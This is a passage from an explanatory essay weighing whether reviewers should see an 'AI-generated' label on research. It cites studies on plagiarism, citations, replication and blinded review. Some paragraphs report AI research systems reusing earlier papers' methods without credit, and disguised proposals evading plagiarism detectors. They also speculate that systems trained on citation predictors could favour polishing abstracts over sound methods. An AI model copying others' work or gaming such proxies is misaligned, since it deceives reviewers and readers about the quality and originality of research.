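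The original authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the original authors. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of the ten papers by The AI Scientist. The systems' makers had chosen these documents to show what the systems could do.

Software could not easily have replaced the experts. The system that wrote the new proposals already included a plagiarism filter, which removed only about 1% of them. In a separate test, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model write proposals that disguised the ideas of known papers. Two other detectors, both language models, recognized about 89% of the matches when shown the disguised proposal and the original side by side, but their success rates were 51% and 69% when they had to find the original with an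 academic search engine. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 disguised proposals submitted to it. Finding the earlier paper is the hard part, and it takes an expert's time and knowledge of the literature.

This is the best available evidence that a rater can find serious problems in AI-generated research if she knows where to look, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the experts knew the source and were also told to presume copying. Blind raters given the same instruction might have found just as much. The instruction may also have encouraged the experts to see copying, and in four cases the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. Most importantly, nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way.

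The label's usefulness depends on that missing comparison. Suppose a venue has 100 papers, 20 of them AI-generated, and enough expert time to search 20 for copying. Suppose also that 24% of the AI papers contain copied methods and that the experts find every case in the papers they search. If they know the source and search the AI papers, they will find about five cases. If they don't know it and pick papers at random, they will find fewer than two on average if 5% of the human papers contain copied methods. But if the human rate is also 24%, a random search will find about five as well, and the label won't help.

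Experiments with human authors give some reason to doubt that knowing the source makes raters search harder or better. In a 1998 experiment described by Boudreau, Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight errors into an article that the *BMJ*, a medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to reviewers, some of whom saw the authors' names. The 221 reviewers who replied found about two of the eight errors on average, and seeing the names made no significant difference. In an experiment that John and colleagues published in 2019, some reviewers learned about authors' conflicts of interest. They thought such conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but the information had no detectable effect on their ratings.

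An AI label could still be more useful than an author's name, because only the label suggests which error to look for. Some tendencies of AI-generated ideas are fairly well documented. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked them to propose a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. A rater who knew this could ask whether the connection in an AI proposal solves a real problem.

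A rater who knows that an idea came from a model should not assume that it is a superficial combination of earlier work. When Chen and colleagues had another language model look for such combinations, it flagged at most 1.2% of the ideas from seven of the nine models. The human ideas also came from published papers, while the researchers did not filter the models' ideas, so some of the difference between the two groups may reflect what editors and reviewers select.

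### What raters would have to know

Even if AI and human papers do differ in quality, knowing the source helps raters only if they also know roughly how large the difference is. Aigner and Cain assume that employers have this kind of knowledge about groups of workers. They argue that an employer who underrates a group will pass over good workers and be outperformed by competitors with more accurate beliefs. Reviewers face little such pressure. If a reviewer marks AI papers down too much, no competitor gains from her mistake, and she may never learn how those papers turned out.

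Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, drop the assumption that people's beliefs about groups are accurate. They separate statistical discrimination based on accurate beliefs from discrimination based on inaccurate ones, and note that false beliefs can persist when people get little feedback. Of 105 economics papers from 1990 to 2018 that tested for discrimination, only seven tested whether inaccurate beliefs could explain it. A researcher who overlooks that possibility may attribute discrimination to dislike when false beliefs caused it.

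An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows how large such mistakes can be. One group of people answered a set of questions. Participants acting as employers then saw their profiles and stated the most they would pay to hire each person. The profiles gave details such as nationality, gender and age, but not how many questions the person had got right. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, though the Americans had done slightly better (a difference that could be chance). When the researchers asked the employers about their beliefs, they found that the employers wrongly expected the Americans to do much worse.

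The researchers then told the employers how each group had performed and asked for ten more offers. The new offers moved significantly toward the facts. This suggests giving research raters the source's track record along with its label. If raters seem to mark AI work down too much, the record could also help explain why. Raters who hold a false belief about the work should adjust once they see the record, while those who simply dislike AI work have little reason to.

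For AI systems, however, even an accurate track record soon goes out of date. Suppose raters learn that AI papers average 1 point lower and settle on the 0.5-point deduction from the earlier example. If newer systems narrow the gap and the raters don't notice, their deduction becomes too large. Once the true gap falls below about 0.47 points, the deduction that originally helped makes their labeled ratings correlate less with quality than blind ratings do.

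Gupta and Pruthi's 24% could mislead people in this way. The figure comes from a few 2024 systems, most of the documents came from one model, and more than two years of new models have followed. Raters who apply it to a new paper are guessing whether later systems copy less, because they are better at research and at searching the literature, or disguise copying more thoroughly.

The label "AI" also covers systems with very different abilities. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 20.6% of the ideas from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as superficial combinations, but only 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also rated how precisely each idea identified the obstacle it was meant to overcome, on a scale from 0 to 3. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.76, the human papers 2.56 and Claude 2.60. Small differences mean little, because GPT-5.4-mini gave all these scores and was also one of the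 nine models that generated ideas. But the gap between Claude and Qwen3-8B is far larger than the gap between Claude and the human papers. Raters who deducted the same amount from all AI work would penalize Claude's ideas for weaknesses found mainly in Qwen3-8B's.

Human involvement also varies, from rerunning every experiment an AI performed to submitting its output unchecked. A better label would name the model and describe which parts a person checked and how. This would give raters more information, but it would also divide past papers into groups with too few known outcomes to estimate a failure rate. A broad label covers more past papers, but many of them involve systems that researchers no longer use.

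## The case that common outcomes cannot judge between the two

The third group doubts that common outcomes can settle the argument between supporters of hiding the source and supporters of showing it, even though both sides can agree to that test. The people who cite a paper, use it or look for mistakes in it usually know its source, and they may share beliefs about AI work, true or false, with the raters who saw the source.

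### How citations can reward the worse judges

The earlier venue has equal numbers of human and AI papers, and in this example the two kinds are equally good. Quality and the error in each panel's ratings again have a standard deviation of 1. The labeled panel takes 1 point off its raw reading of every AI paper, which is equivalent to a 0.5-point deduction in the earlier table. Later readers also see the label. On the same scale, a paper's citations equal its quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus 1 point if an AI wrote it.

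| Ratings | Correlation with citations | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Labeled | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Anyone who had only the citations would conclude that the label improved the ratings, when in fact it made them worse.

The deduction applies to half the papers, so it adds 0.25 to the variance of the labeled ratings and of the citations, bringing each to 2.25. The blind ratings have a variance of 2. Blind ratings and citations share only quality, which has a variance of 1, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2.25), or 0.47. Labeled ratings and citations also share the deduction, which raises their covariance to 1.25 and their correlation to 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, so the shared prejudice makes the labeled ratings look more accurate.

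This can happen even when later readers are less harsh than the raters. If the raters still deduct 1 point, labeled ratings correlate better with citations than blind ratings do once the citation penalty exceeds about 0.24 points.

The false advantage disappears if an analyst looks only at the AI papers, where both panels' ratings correlate 0.50 with citations and 0.71 with quality. But then, as before, she can't test the size of the discount for AI work as a class.

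She could also compare the average blind ratings of the two kinds of paper. Here they are equal, but that doesn't show whether the lower citations of AI papers are unfair. The AI papers may be just as good and cited less because of prejudice, or they may read as well as human ones but fail more often in ways that only later users discover. If they do fail more often, the labeled panel was right. The argument for showing the source depends on such hidden weaknesses, and citation counts alone can't distinguish them from prejudice.

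### Measures that turn into targets

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues more broadly against relying on such measures, focusing on software that reviews papers. She examined 23 recent papers that propose signs of research quality for AI to detect, such as whether a result replicates, whether it survives changes to the analysis, and whether the authors registered their plan before collecting data.

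Hullman accepts what she calls integrity filtering, which checks that a paper is what it claims to be: the code produces the reported numbers, the references exist, and the authors didn't plagiarize. Epistemic filtering uses detectable signs to rank papers by scientific value. She argues that nobody has found a set of signs that is both necessary and sufficient for good science. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centered models it later replaced, so a filter that ranked models by accuracy would have placed it below them.

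Incentives add to the problem. When a venue rewards a sign of some quality it can't observe, authors put more effort into the sign and less into things nobody measures, such as better theory. Hullman therefore thinks any review tool can be gamed. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, she adds that this includes tools that only advise human reviewers, because their checks still encourage authors to produce more work that passes them.

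Her argument applies to any outcome used to judge ratings, though she isn't writing about source labels. AI researchers are already training systems on one such outcome, citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model called Scientific Judge, which learns from pairs of papers from the same field and year, with the more cited paper marked as the better one. Its judgments are then used as the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, use a similar method with more than 100,000 computer science papers. They call citations a noisy proxy and try to make their evaluation less circular by comparing the model's ideas with past ideas for the same research goal.

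A system trained directly on predicted citations might get better at attracting citations faster than it gets better at research. Citations would then overstate the quality of its papers relative to human ones, even though human authors want citations too. Some results in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) make this a reasonable worry. The models in that study predicted how often researchers would cite computational linguistics papers. Predictions from the title and abstract had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with actual citations, compared with 0.40 for predictions from the methods section. A system trained to score well on such a predictor might therefore gain more by improving its abstracts than by improving its methods.

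Hoepner and colleagues nonetheless propose predicted citations as a way to evaluate AI-generated research, partly because citation data are easy to collect. They regard neither citations nor review scores as a definitive measure of quality, since an author's popularity can affect citations and a reviewer's fit with the field can affect scores. Across 15,002 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations per month (on a logarithmic scale) was only 0.193. The sample excludes rejected papers, which probably lowers the correlation.

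A comparison of the two panels can still be biased when the link is this weak. In the example above, noisier citations lower both panels' correlations in the same proportion. If noise lowered the blind panel's correlation to 0.19, the labeled panel's would still be higher, at 0.23.

*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) raises the worry that AI will produce so many passable papers that citation counts will no longer reflect understanding. It suggests that human reviewers, however imperfect, may be the best safeguard. That may be so, but without outcomes we trust, we cannot check which reviewers are reliable.

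### Citations and use

Hiding an author's name can affect what happens to a piece of work long after its first reading. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organization that writes technical standards for the Internet. Its staff announced each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, busy clerks often replaced some of the authors' names in these emails with "et al", although the proposal's front page still listed them.

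Simcoe and Waguespack compared proposals by people who had chaired an IETF working group, a position similar to a journal editor's, with proposals by other authors. This let them subtract any general disadvantage of being announced at a busy time. Proposals with a chair's name in the email were 10 percentage points more likely to be published eventually, compared with a 5.5% chance for other authors. Hiding the name removed 6.6 of those 10 points. However, only 127 proposals had a hidden chair, and when the analysis included authors' past publications, the effect was associated with those publications rather than the chair's position, so it is unclear what readers were responding to in a name.

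Attention seems to be part of the explanation. IETF members discussed a chair's proposal on more mailing lists when the email showed the chair's name. Names made no difference to whether drafts from working groups were published, but members were likely to read those drafts anyway. An AI label could have the same effect as leaving out a chair's name if it leads people to skip a paper they would otherwise have improved or cited.

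The evidence on citations is weaker because every published IETF document lists all its authors, so Simcoe and Waguespack could only compare how often documents by chairs and non-chairs were cited. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more often, while citations from patents and journal articles showed no clear difference. The chairs' documents may have been especially useful to insiders, or insiders may have cited them out of respect, and the patent and journal counts were too imprecise to tell which.

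Simcoe and Waguespack used the citations to test for fairness. If chairs had an easier path to publication, their published work should be worse on average and attract fewer citations. It did not attract fewer, so they tentatively concluded that a chair's name was a useful sign of quality. But they warned that the test fails if citations also favor chairs. They compared this to using convictions to check whether police search people fairly, which doesn't work if the courts are prejudiced against the same people.

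Even when prejudice plays no part, citations can favor unsound work. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading journals in psychology and economics and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. In a sample of papers that cited the failed ones after the replication results came out, only 12% mentioned the failure.

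Experts had also bet on which findings would replicate, and they had less confidence in the papers with more citations. They predicted replication well, but would score poorly if their ratings were checked against citations. If an AI label made raters more skeptical of exciting but fragile results, it could improve their replication forecasts and worsen their citation forecasts.

Other studies have found different relationships between citations and replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% after the failure became public. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. In systems biology, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible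 models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models averaged 3.4 more citations than those without. The relationship may depend on the field and the kind of check, so researchers would have to establish it for AI-generated work before using citations as evidence of soundness.

Whether others use a piece of work depends on formal rules as well as on its quality. Only working-group drafts can become official IETF standards, and 47% of those drafts reached publication, compared with 7% of proposals that individuals submitted. Working groups commission much of their own work, so some of this gap probably reflects real usefulness. But the submission route matters too, and a rule about AI would have a similar effect. If a company bans AI-generated code, its engineers won't use even the best of it. Even without a written rule, the level of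 trust in AI can reduce or increase use. For example, a laboratory that built an AI system may adopt the system's results more readily than outsiders would.

Using adoption to check ratings is especially circular when the same person provides both. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models how willing scientists were to adopt AI-generated research ideas. A scientist's own rating of how probable an idea was mattered far more than her ratings of its feasibility or novelty. Relying on that rating is sensible, but if it was wrong, her decision to adopt the idea was probably wrong for the same reason.

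### Discovered errors depend on how hard people look

The number of errors people find in a paper depends on how many it contains and how thoroughly they search. The *BMJ* reviewers described earlier found about a quarter of the errors planted in an article. If each reader independently has a one-in-four chance of catching any given error, two readers will find 44% of the errors on average, and ten will find 94%.

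If AI papers get ten suspicious readers each and human papers get two, readers will find more than twice as many errors in the AI papers even if both contain the same number. A panel that saw the labels and expected more errors in AI work would then seem right. But the label could also drive readers away from AI papers, in which case their errors would go unnoticed and the panel would seem unfair.

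Attention may influence retractions in the same way. *Self-correction in science* reports that retracted papers, like the papers that failed to replicate in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study, were more heavily cited. Perhaps more people check well-known papers, or perhaps surprising claims are both more popular and more often wrong.

The same study found that retraction cut a paper's citations by more than half in the following years, so one outcome can cause another. If people search AI papers harder for errors, they will find more, and the resulting retractions will lower citations. A researcher who treats the errors and the citations as independent confirmations of the labeled ratings would count the same bias twice.

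### Who replicates a study, and what replication measures

Replication is a less objective outcome than it looks, because someone has to choose which studies to replicate. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited clinical studies. Selection also affects large projects, even though they can start from a random sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a project with 1,500 eligible papers from 54 journals. Its teams started work on 198 papers and completed replications of 164. Feasibility, resources and the researchers' interests all affected the choice, and psychology papers made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed ones.

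If researchers' interests can affect which papers they replicate, so can their beliefs about AI. Skeptics might pick the AI papers that look most likely to fail, while developers might pay for replications of their systems' strongest results. The replication rate of AI papers would then depend partly on which group was more active.

A replication team also has many decisions to make, because no replication exactly matches the original study. The 2026 project gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used President Obama as a stimulus. A new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the team thinks the original claim was about. A team that expects an AI-generated finding to fail could, in good faith, choose a version that makes failure more likely. The project limited this freedom by having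 reviewers examine each plan in advance.

People can disagree about whether a replication succeeded even when they have the same data. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 49% of the papers replicated. Under the project's twelve other standards, success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. If someone chooses the standard after learning the source, the label can influence whether they count the replication as a success.

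Hullman points out that even a perfectly neutral replication doesn't test whether a claim is true. If some of the test data leaked into a model's training data, the model may beat its competitors every time someone repeats the experiment, because the leak is still there. A real improvement may also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it reliably.

She uses a statistical model of 100 psychology studies to calculate how useful an exact replication would be to a reviewer deciding whether to flag a study as fragile. In the model, each study has a hidden signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the true effect relative to the random error in its estimate. The replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

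| What the reviewer wants to know | Correct decisions without the replication | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reported effect in the right direction? | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Is the signal-to-noise ratio at least 2.8? | 79.4% | 86.2% |

A ratio of 2.8 gives a study an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The replication clearly helps with this question. It doesn't change the reviewer's decision about the direction of the effect, because the original direction is still more likely right than wrong even if the replication fails.

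A failed replication still makes the original direction less probable, and a forecaster who states probabilities could use that to improve her Brier score. The zero applies to a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But Hullman's main point still matters for comparing panels. One panel may predict replication better because it recognizes strong signals, without being any better at telling which claims are true.

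### Choosing an outcome the label can't influence

Hullman doesn't conclude that people should stop using such measures. She wants anyone who proposes one to say what hidden property it is meant to reveal, what decision it should inform, how it might fail, and how authors might adapt to it. For a comparison of blind and labeled ratings, the researcher should also ask three things about the source:

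- Did the people who produced the outcome know the source?
- Did they put the same effort into every paper?
- Would the outcome have changed if someone had swapped the labels and left the papers alone?

The last question separates the effect of the label from the effect of the work. If AI papers fail more often because the AI made more mistakes, a good outcome measure should capture that, but not the effect of what people assumed after reading the label. Hiding the source from replication teams isn't enough to pass this test, because a sponsor who knows the source may still have chosen which papers to replicate.

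Ordinary citations fail all three tests if readers know the source and let it influence them. In an experiment with 530 submissions, one outcome was the impact factor of the journal that later published a paper. This measure may also fail the tests if the journal's editors know who the authors are.

Replication can be a fair test of the two kinds of rating if a coordinator picks the papers at random, removes names and AI-use statements from the text and code, and gives the papers to teams that aren't told the source. The coordinator should fix the sample size, the design and the standard for success in advance. A team that spends months with a paper's code may still work out who or what wrote it, so the coordinator should ask each team to guess at the end and count the blinding as failed if most guesses are right.

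Even this kind of replication would miss some important failures. The AI-generated proposals that Gupta and Pruthi found to be copying earlier methods might still replicate, since the original methods may work. Replication would also miss a leak in the test data if the replication team reused the affected data.

Some mathematical claims can be checked more strictly by translating the proof into a formal language and running a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, to check every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so swapping the labels makes no difference at that stage. The translation is harder to keep fair. If AI developers translate all their systems' proofs but most mathematicians don't translate theirs, we can learn little about a human paper from its lack of a formal proof. The researcher would need to spend the same translation effort on every paper and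 treat an unfinished translation as unknown, not as a failure. Someone would also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. If every proof in the sample passes, the researcher still can't tell from the results which panel ranked the papers better.

For papers that claim a method performs well, a researcher can run the method on data its authors never used. The researcher should score every method with the same script. Hullman mentions poorly tuned competitors as another way for a false improvement to replicate, so the researcher should also tune the competing methods as carefully as the paper's own. With AI-generated work, the test data should be newer than the system's training data. Otherwise the system may have seen the answers, and hiding the label would not remove that advantage. The score shows how well the method works on those data, but not whether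 the paper correctly explains why it works.

An equal-effort error search gives each paper the same number of checkers, hours and tools, and hides the source from the checkers. This conflicts with the argument that a label tells raters where to look, because checkers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper may not think to search for copied methods. They can avoid this problem by checking every paper against one list of the typical errors in both human and AI work. This takes expert time for human papers that may not need it, but it would also provide the comparison that Gupta and Pruthi's study lacked.

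Even when checkers spend equal hours on human and AI papers, the AI mistakes may be harder to spot. A researcher can estimate the difference by planting errors in some papers of each kind and counting how many the checkers catch. Suppose the checkers find real errors in 10% of the papers of each kind, but catch half of the planted errors in the human papers and only a quarter of those in the AI papers. If the real errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the true rates are closer to 20% for human papers and 40% for AI papers.

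None of these outcomes measures importance. A correct proof may interest no one, and a trivial finding may replicate every time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested AI agents on open scientific problems, using checklists fixed before scientists saw any of the AI-generated papers. The checklist results matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper met the requirements of its research direction. On questions about quality and impact, agreement fell to about 69%, with wide confidence intervals. Expert reviewers judge those questions in the benchmark.

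To measure importance fairly, a researcher might ask new experts several years later which papers had turned out to matter, without telling them the source. These experts would know more about the field, but they could still share some of the original blind panel's mistakes. For example, polished writing might mislead both panels, which would make blind ratings look more accurate than they were.

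## An experiment that rated 530 submissions both ways

*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the full comparison, but on human research and with authors' names in place of an AI label. Reviewers rated 530 submissions to the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making both with and without the authors' names, and the team then followed the work for more than six years. The society's members had disagreed about whether names give reviewers useful information.

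Authors submitted only 600-word abstracts and competed for 108 talks. At least three reviewers who saw the authors' names (single-blind) and at least three who didn't (double-blind) rated each abstract from 1 to 9. The team randomly assigned each of the 112 reviewers to one system. Each reviewer rated about 31 abstracts, and Boudreau puts the total at nearly 3,500 reviews. Unlike the papers in the *American Economic Review*'s test, which each went through only one system, every abstract here went through both, so differences in the quality of the work can't explain why the two sets of ratings differ.

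Some reviewers are more generous than others, so the team rescaled each reviewer's ratings to a common average and spread. Because each reviewer worked under only one system, the rescaling also removed any general leniency or harshness that seeing names might have caused. The experiment can therefore test how well each set of ratings orders the submissions (discrimination), but not whether the ratings are too high or too low overall (calibration).

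### Disagreement between reviewers

Submissions' average single-blind and double-blind ratings had a correlation of 0.54. Selecting 108 talks by each set of ratings would have produced two lists with about 43 talks (40%) in common. Two random selections of that size would share about 20%.

The names don't necessarily account for the other 65 talks, since according to Boudreau, reviewers who worked under the same system disagreed to a similar degree. In INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, Pleskac calls the variability between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw". Reviewers also agreed least about the submissions competing for talks. The correlation between the two systems was about 0.45 among low-rated submissions and 0.19 among high-rated ones.

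### Which authors each system favored

The study's online supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, estimates how ratings varied with each author characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations of the ratings, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

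| Characteristic | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| First author is a PhD student, not a full professor | 0.62 [0.15, 1.07] | 0.05 [−0.43, 0.53] |
| First author is a research scientist, not a full professor | 0.67 [0.16, 1.18] | 0.06 [−0.47, 0.59] |
| Authors' average seniority is one standard deviation higher | 0.15 [0.07, 0.23] | 0.06 [−0.03, 0.14] |
| First author is Asian, not White | −0.07 [−0.23, 0.09] | 0.10 [−0.07, 0.27] |
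| First author is a man, not a woman | 0.18 [0.00, 0.36] | 0.38 [0.20, 0.57] |

Showing reviewers the authors' names helped submissions with student first authors and those with senior authors, so single-blind review may have most favored student projects with well-known supervisors. Asian first authors did relatively better when reviewers couldn't see names. Of the 108 top-rated submissions, 19 had an Asian first author under single-blind review and 29 did under double-blind review.

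The result for gender is harder to interpret. Male first authors had a larger advantage when reviewers did not see names, yet the double-blind top 108 would have included slightly more women as first authors, 39 compared with 35. Pleskac and colleagues advise caution about this result, and the same caution applies to most of the table. When they tested all the characteristics together, a model that assumed seeing names did not change how reviewers treated those characteristics predicted the ratings at least as well as a model that assumed it did. In a conventional analysis, the differences for gender, seniority and race were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The team added race to the analysis only after the journal's referees suggested it.

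### What the ratings predicted

The team measured several outcomes. At the conference, faculty, students and postdocs rated the quality of the talks, and research assistants estimated attendance and counted raised hands. Faculty judges rated student posters, 57 of which came from submissions reviewed both ways. Later, the team checked whether each submission had led to a journal article and looked up the journal's *impact factor*, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles.

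The next table shows how strongly the ratings predicted each outcome. An asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero.

| Outcome | Submissions | Single-blind ratings | Double-blind ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk quality | 107 | 0.048 [−0.092, 0.190] | −0.018 [−0.139, 0.106] |
| Attendance at the talk | 107 | −0.119 [−0.438, 0.207] | −0.117 [−0.397, 0.166] |
| Questions at the talk | 105 | 0.017 [−0.326, 0.368] | 0.164 [−0.158, 0.495] |
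| Poster quality | 57 | 0.177 [0.058, 0.292]* | 0.163 [0.033, 0.291]* |
| Talk and poster quality combined | 163 | 0.326 [0.112, 0.536]* | 0.191 [−0.022, 0.400] |
| Publication | 530 | 0.184 [−0.049, 0.410] | 0.368 [0.132, 0.604]* |
| Impact factor of the journal | 173 | 0.204 [0.001, 0.409]* | 0.131 [−0.075, 0.342] |

Neither set of ratings predicted the quality of the talks, the size of the audience or the number of questions. The results don't support the view of the society members who had valued names as a guide to good speakers and large audiences.

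The coefficients in the publication row appear to be changes in log-odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome. If so, a one-unit higher score from the double-blind reviewers multiplies a submission's odds of publication by 1.45, compared with 1.20 for the single-blind reviewers. About 52% of all submissions reached a journal, so an average submission's chance would rise to roughly 61% with the higher double-blind score or 57% with the higher single-blind score. The double-blind coefficient is twice as large, and only its interval excludes zero.

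The blind ratings may have been better at predicting publication, but the opposite is also quite possible. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, and a coefficient of 0.28 is well inside both. Because there can be a real difference even when intervals overlap, it is better to estimate the difference directly. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which allows for the correlation of 0.54 between the two sets, gives a difference of 0.18 with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6.

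If we counted asterisks, the winner would vary by row. Only the single-blind ratings have an asterisk for impact factor and for talk and poster quality combined. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that the two systems predicted poster quality and publication similarly.

The regressions also include both sets of ratings at once, so each coefficient measures incremental validity, meaning what one set adds to the other. This doesn't isolate the value of hiding or showing names, because with ratings this noisy, any second panel adds information by adding reviewers. If two panels of three correlate at 0.54, the standard formula for averaging implies that two panels of six would correlate at about 0.70, even if all twelve reviewers had the same information. To test whether a blind panel adds more to a named panel than extra reviewers would, a researcher would have to compare it with a second named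 panel.

### How small a difference the experiment could find

We need to know how small a difference the experiment could have detected before we take "similarly" to mean "equally". To estimate this, Pleskac and colleagues generated artificial data 10,000 times for each of many possible differences between two correlations and counted how often the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

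| True difference between the correlations | Detected with 530 submissions | Detected with 108 talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 73% | 19% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 33% |
| 0.30 | Over 99% | 67% |

An experiment with 530 submissions would usually detect a difference of 0.20 and usually miss one of 0.10. With only the 108 talks, it would miss a difference of 0.20 two times out of three, so the null results for talks are weak evidence about which system is better. The talks were also among the highest-rated submissions, and reviewers barely agreed on how to rank those.

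The simulation somewhat understates the chance of detecting a difference, because it drew separate data for the two correlations, while the real experiment collected both sets of ratings on the same submissions. Pleskac and colleagues also expected their regressions to be more sensitive than a simple comparison of correlations. But if both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the publication coefficients would correspond to correlations with publication of roughly 0.19 for the single-blind ratings and 0.23 for the double-blind ones. An experiment with 530 submissions would usually miss a gap of 0.04, even with the more sensitive analysis.

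This matters for AI labels because even the best possible use of a label may not improve prediction by much more than that. In the two earlier examples where a label helped, using it perfectly raised the correlation with quality by only 0.03 and 0.06. Real outcomes are noisier than true quality, so the gains in a real study would be smaller. Even if raters used a source label perfectly, an experiment this large would probably find no difference.

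### Publication and impact factor as judges

In 2020, the team searched Google Scholar for each submission's title and first author and found 130 published articles. It then emailed each remaining submission's corresponding author, and by 18 December the replies had added 54, for a total of 184. A further search in March 2025, which included authors' CVs, raised the total to 276. Judging the ratings at the end of 2020 would therefore have meant counting the 92 later additions as failures, although the first search may have missed some that were already in print.

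Publication has other weaknesses as a test of research quality. Journal referees and editors decide what gets published, and they may share the conference reviewers' tastes. Publication also depends on whether the authors continue the project. Doctoral students made up 37% of the first authors, and a good study by a student who leaves academia may never reach a journal.

A more specific problem with impact factor is that it was related to the prestige of the authors' institutions. The team scored each institution's prestige using citation rates, appearances in the conference's programs over ten years, and the original reviewers' opinions. The average prestige of a submission's authors predicted the impact factor of the journal where the work appeared (coefficient 0.321 [0.073, 0.566]), but not whether the work reached a journal at all (−0.279 [−0.714, 0.157]).

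Authors at prestigious institutions may do more important work and so get into better journals. They may also submit to better journals more often, or editors may favor them. These data can't separate the explanations, but if either of the last two is right, impact factor partly measures status. Raters who see names could then predict impact factor better by responding to status themselves, as in the earlier example where raters and later readers shared a prejudice. That would fit the impact-factor row, where only the single-blind ratings have an asterisk, but the difference between the two sets of ratings is too small to be evidence for it.

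Impact factor also seems to depend on the field. Among submissions with several authors, first authors with a marketing PhD were less likely than psychologists to publish the work, but the work they did publish appeared in journals with higher impact factors. A rater who knew only the author's field could therefore appear to be good at judging research.

The impact-factor result is fragile. The lower end of the single-blind interval is 0.001, just above zero, and Boudreau describes the study as finding no correlation between ratings and impact factor. The impact-factor regression covers 173 articles, while another regression in the supplement covers 220, so the first may not include the articles found in 2025.

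### A second conference

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. In late 2019, two blind and two non-blind reviewers scored each of 657 submissions, which included a two-page summary of the work. The blind scores predicted each paper's citations and publication status five years later about as well as the non-blind scores did. The papers each system would have accepted also had similar citation counts, and Uchida rules out an average difference of more than 5 citations, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

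Cosyne reviewers who saw names scored papers by non-students almost 0.25 standard deviations higher than papers by students, and hiding the names shrank the gap by more than 60%. At the judgment conference, visible names helped students instead. The same fact about an author can evidently raise ratings in one community and lower them in another, and an AI label might do the same.

Institutional prestige had a more consistent effect. Hiding names weakened the association between prestige and ratings by around 30% at both conferences, and the gap between open and blind papers in Zhao and colleagues' ICLR data was about as large. Most of the association remained when reviewers couldn't see names. Either the submissions from prestigious institutions were better, or reviewers could often guess where they came from.

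Uchida ran a second experiment at Cosyne to find out why names changed the scores. Reviewers predicted each paper's citations and publication status, how good the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would benefit if it were accepted. Most of the gap between students and non-students arose because reviewers had aims other than choosing the best paper, and especially because they expected students to give worse talks. Mistaken beliefs about the quality of students' papers explained some of the rest. Neither factor explained the gap between institutions, which Uchida considers consistent with animus or a simple preference for top-ranked institutions.

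### What the society's members expected

A year after the conference, Pleskac and colleagues surveyed the society's mailing list and received 173 responses. Respondents considered double-blind review much fairer, though those with more reviewing experience saw a smaller difference. *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that the scientists surveyed preferred double-blind review. The researchers also asked respondents which system would better predict the quality of talks, though neither had predicted it in the experiment.

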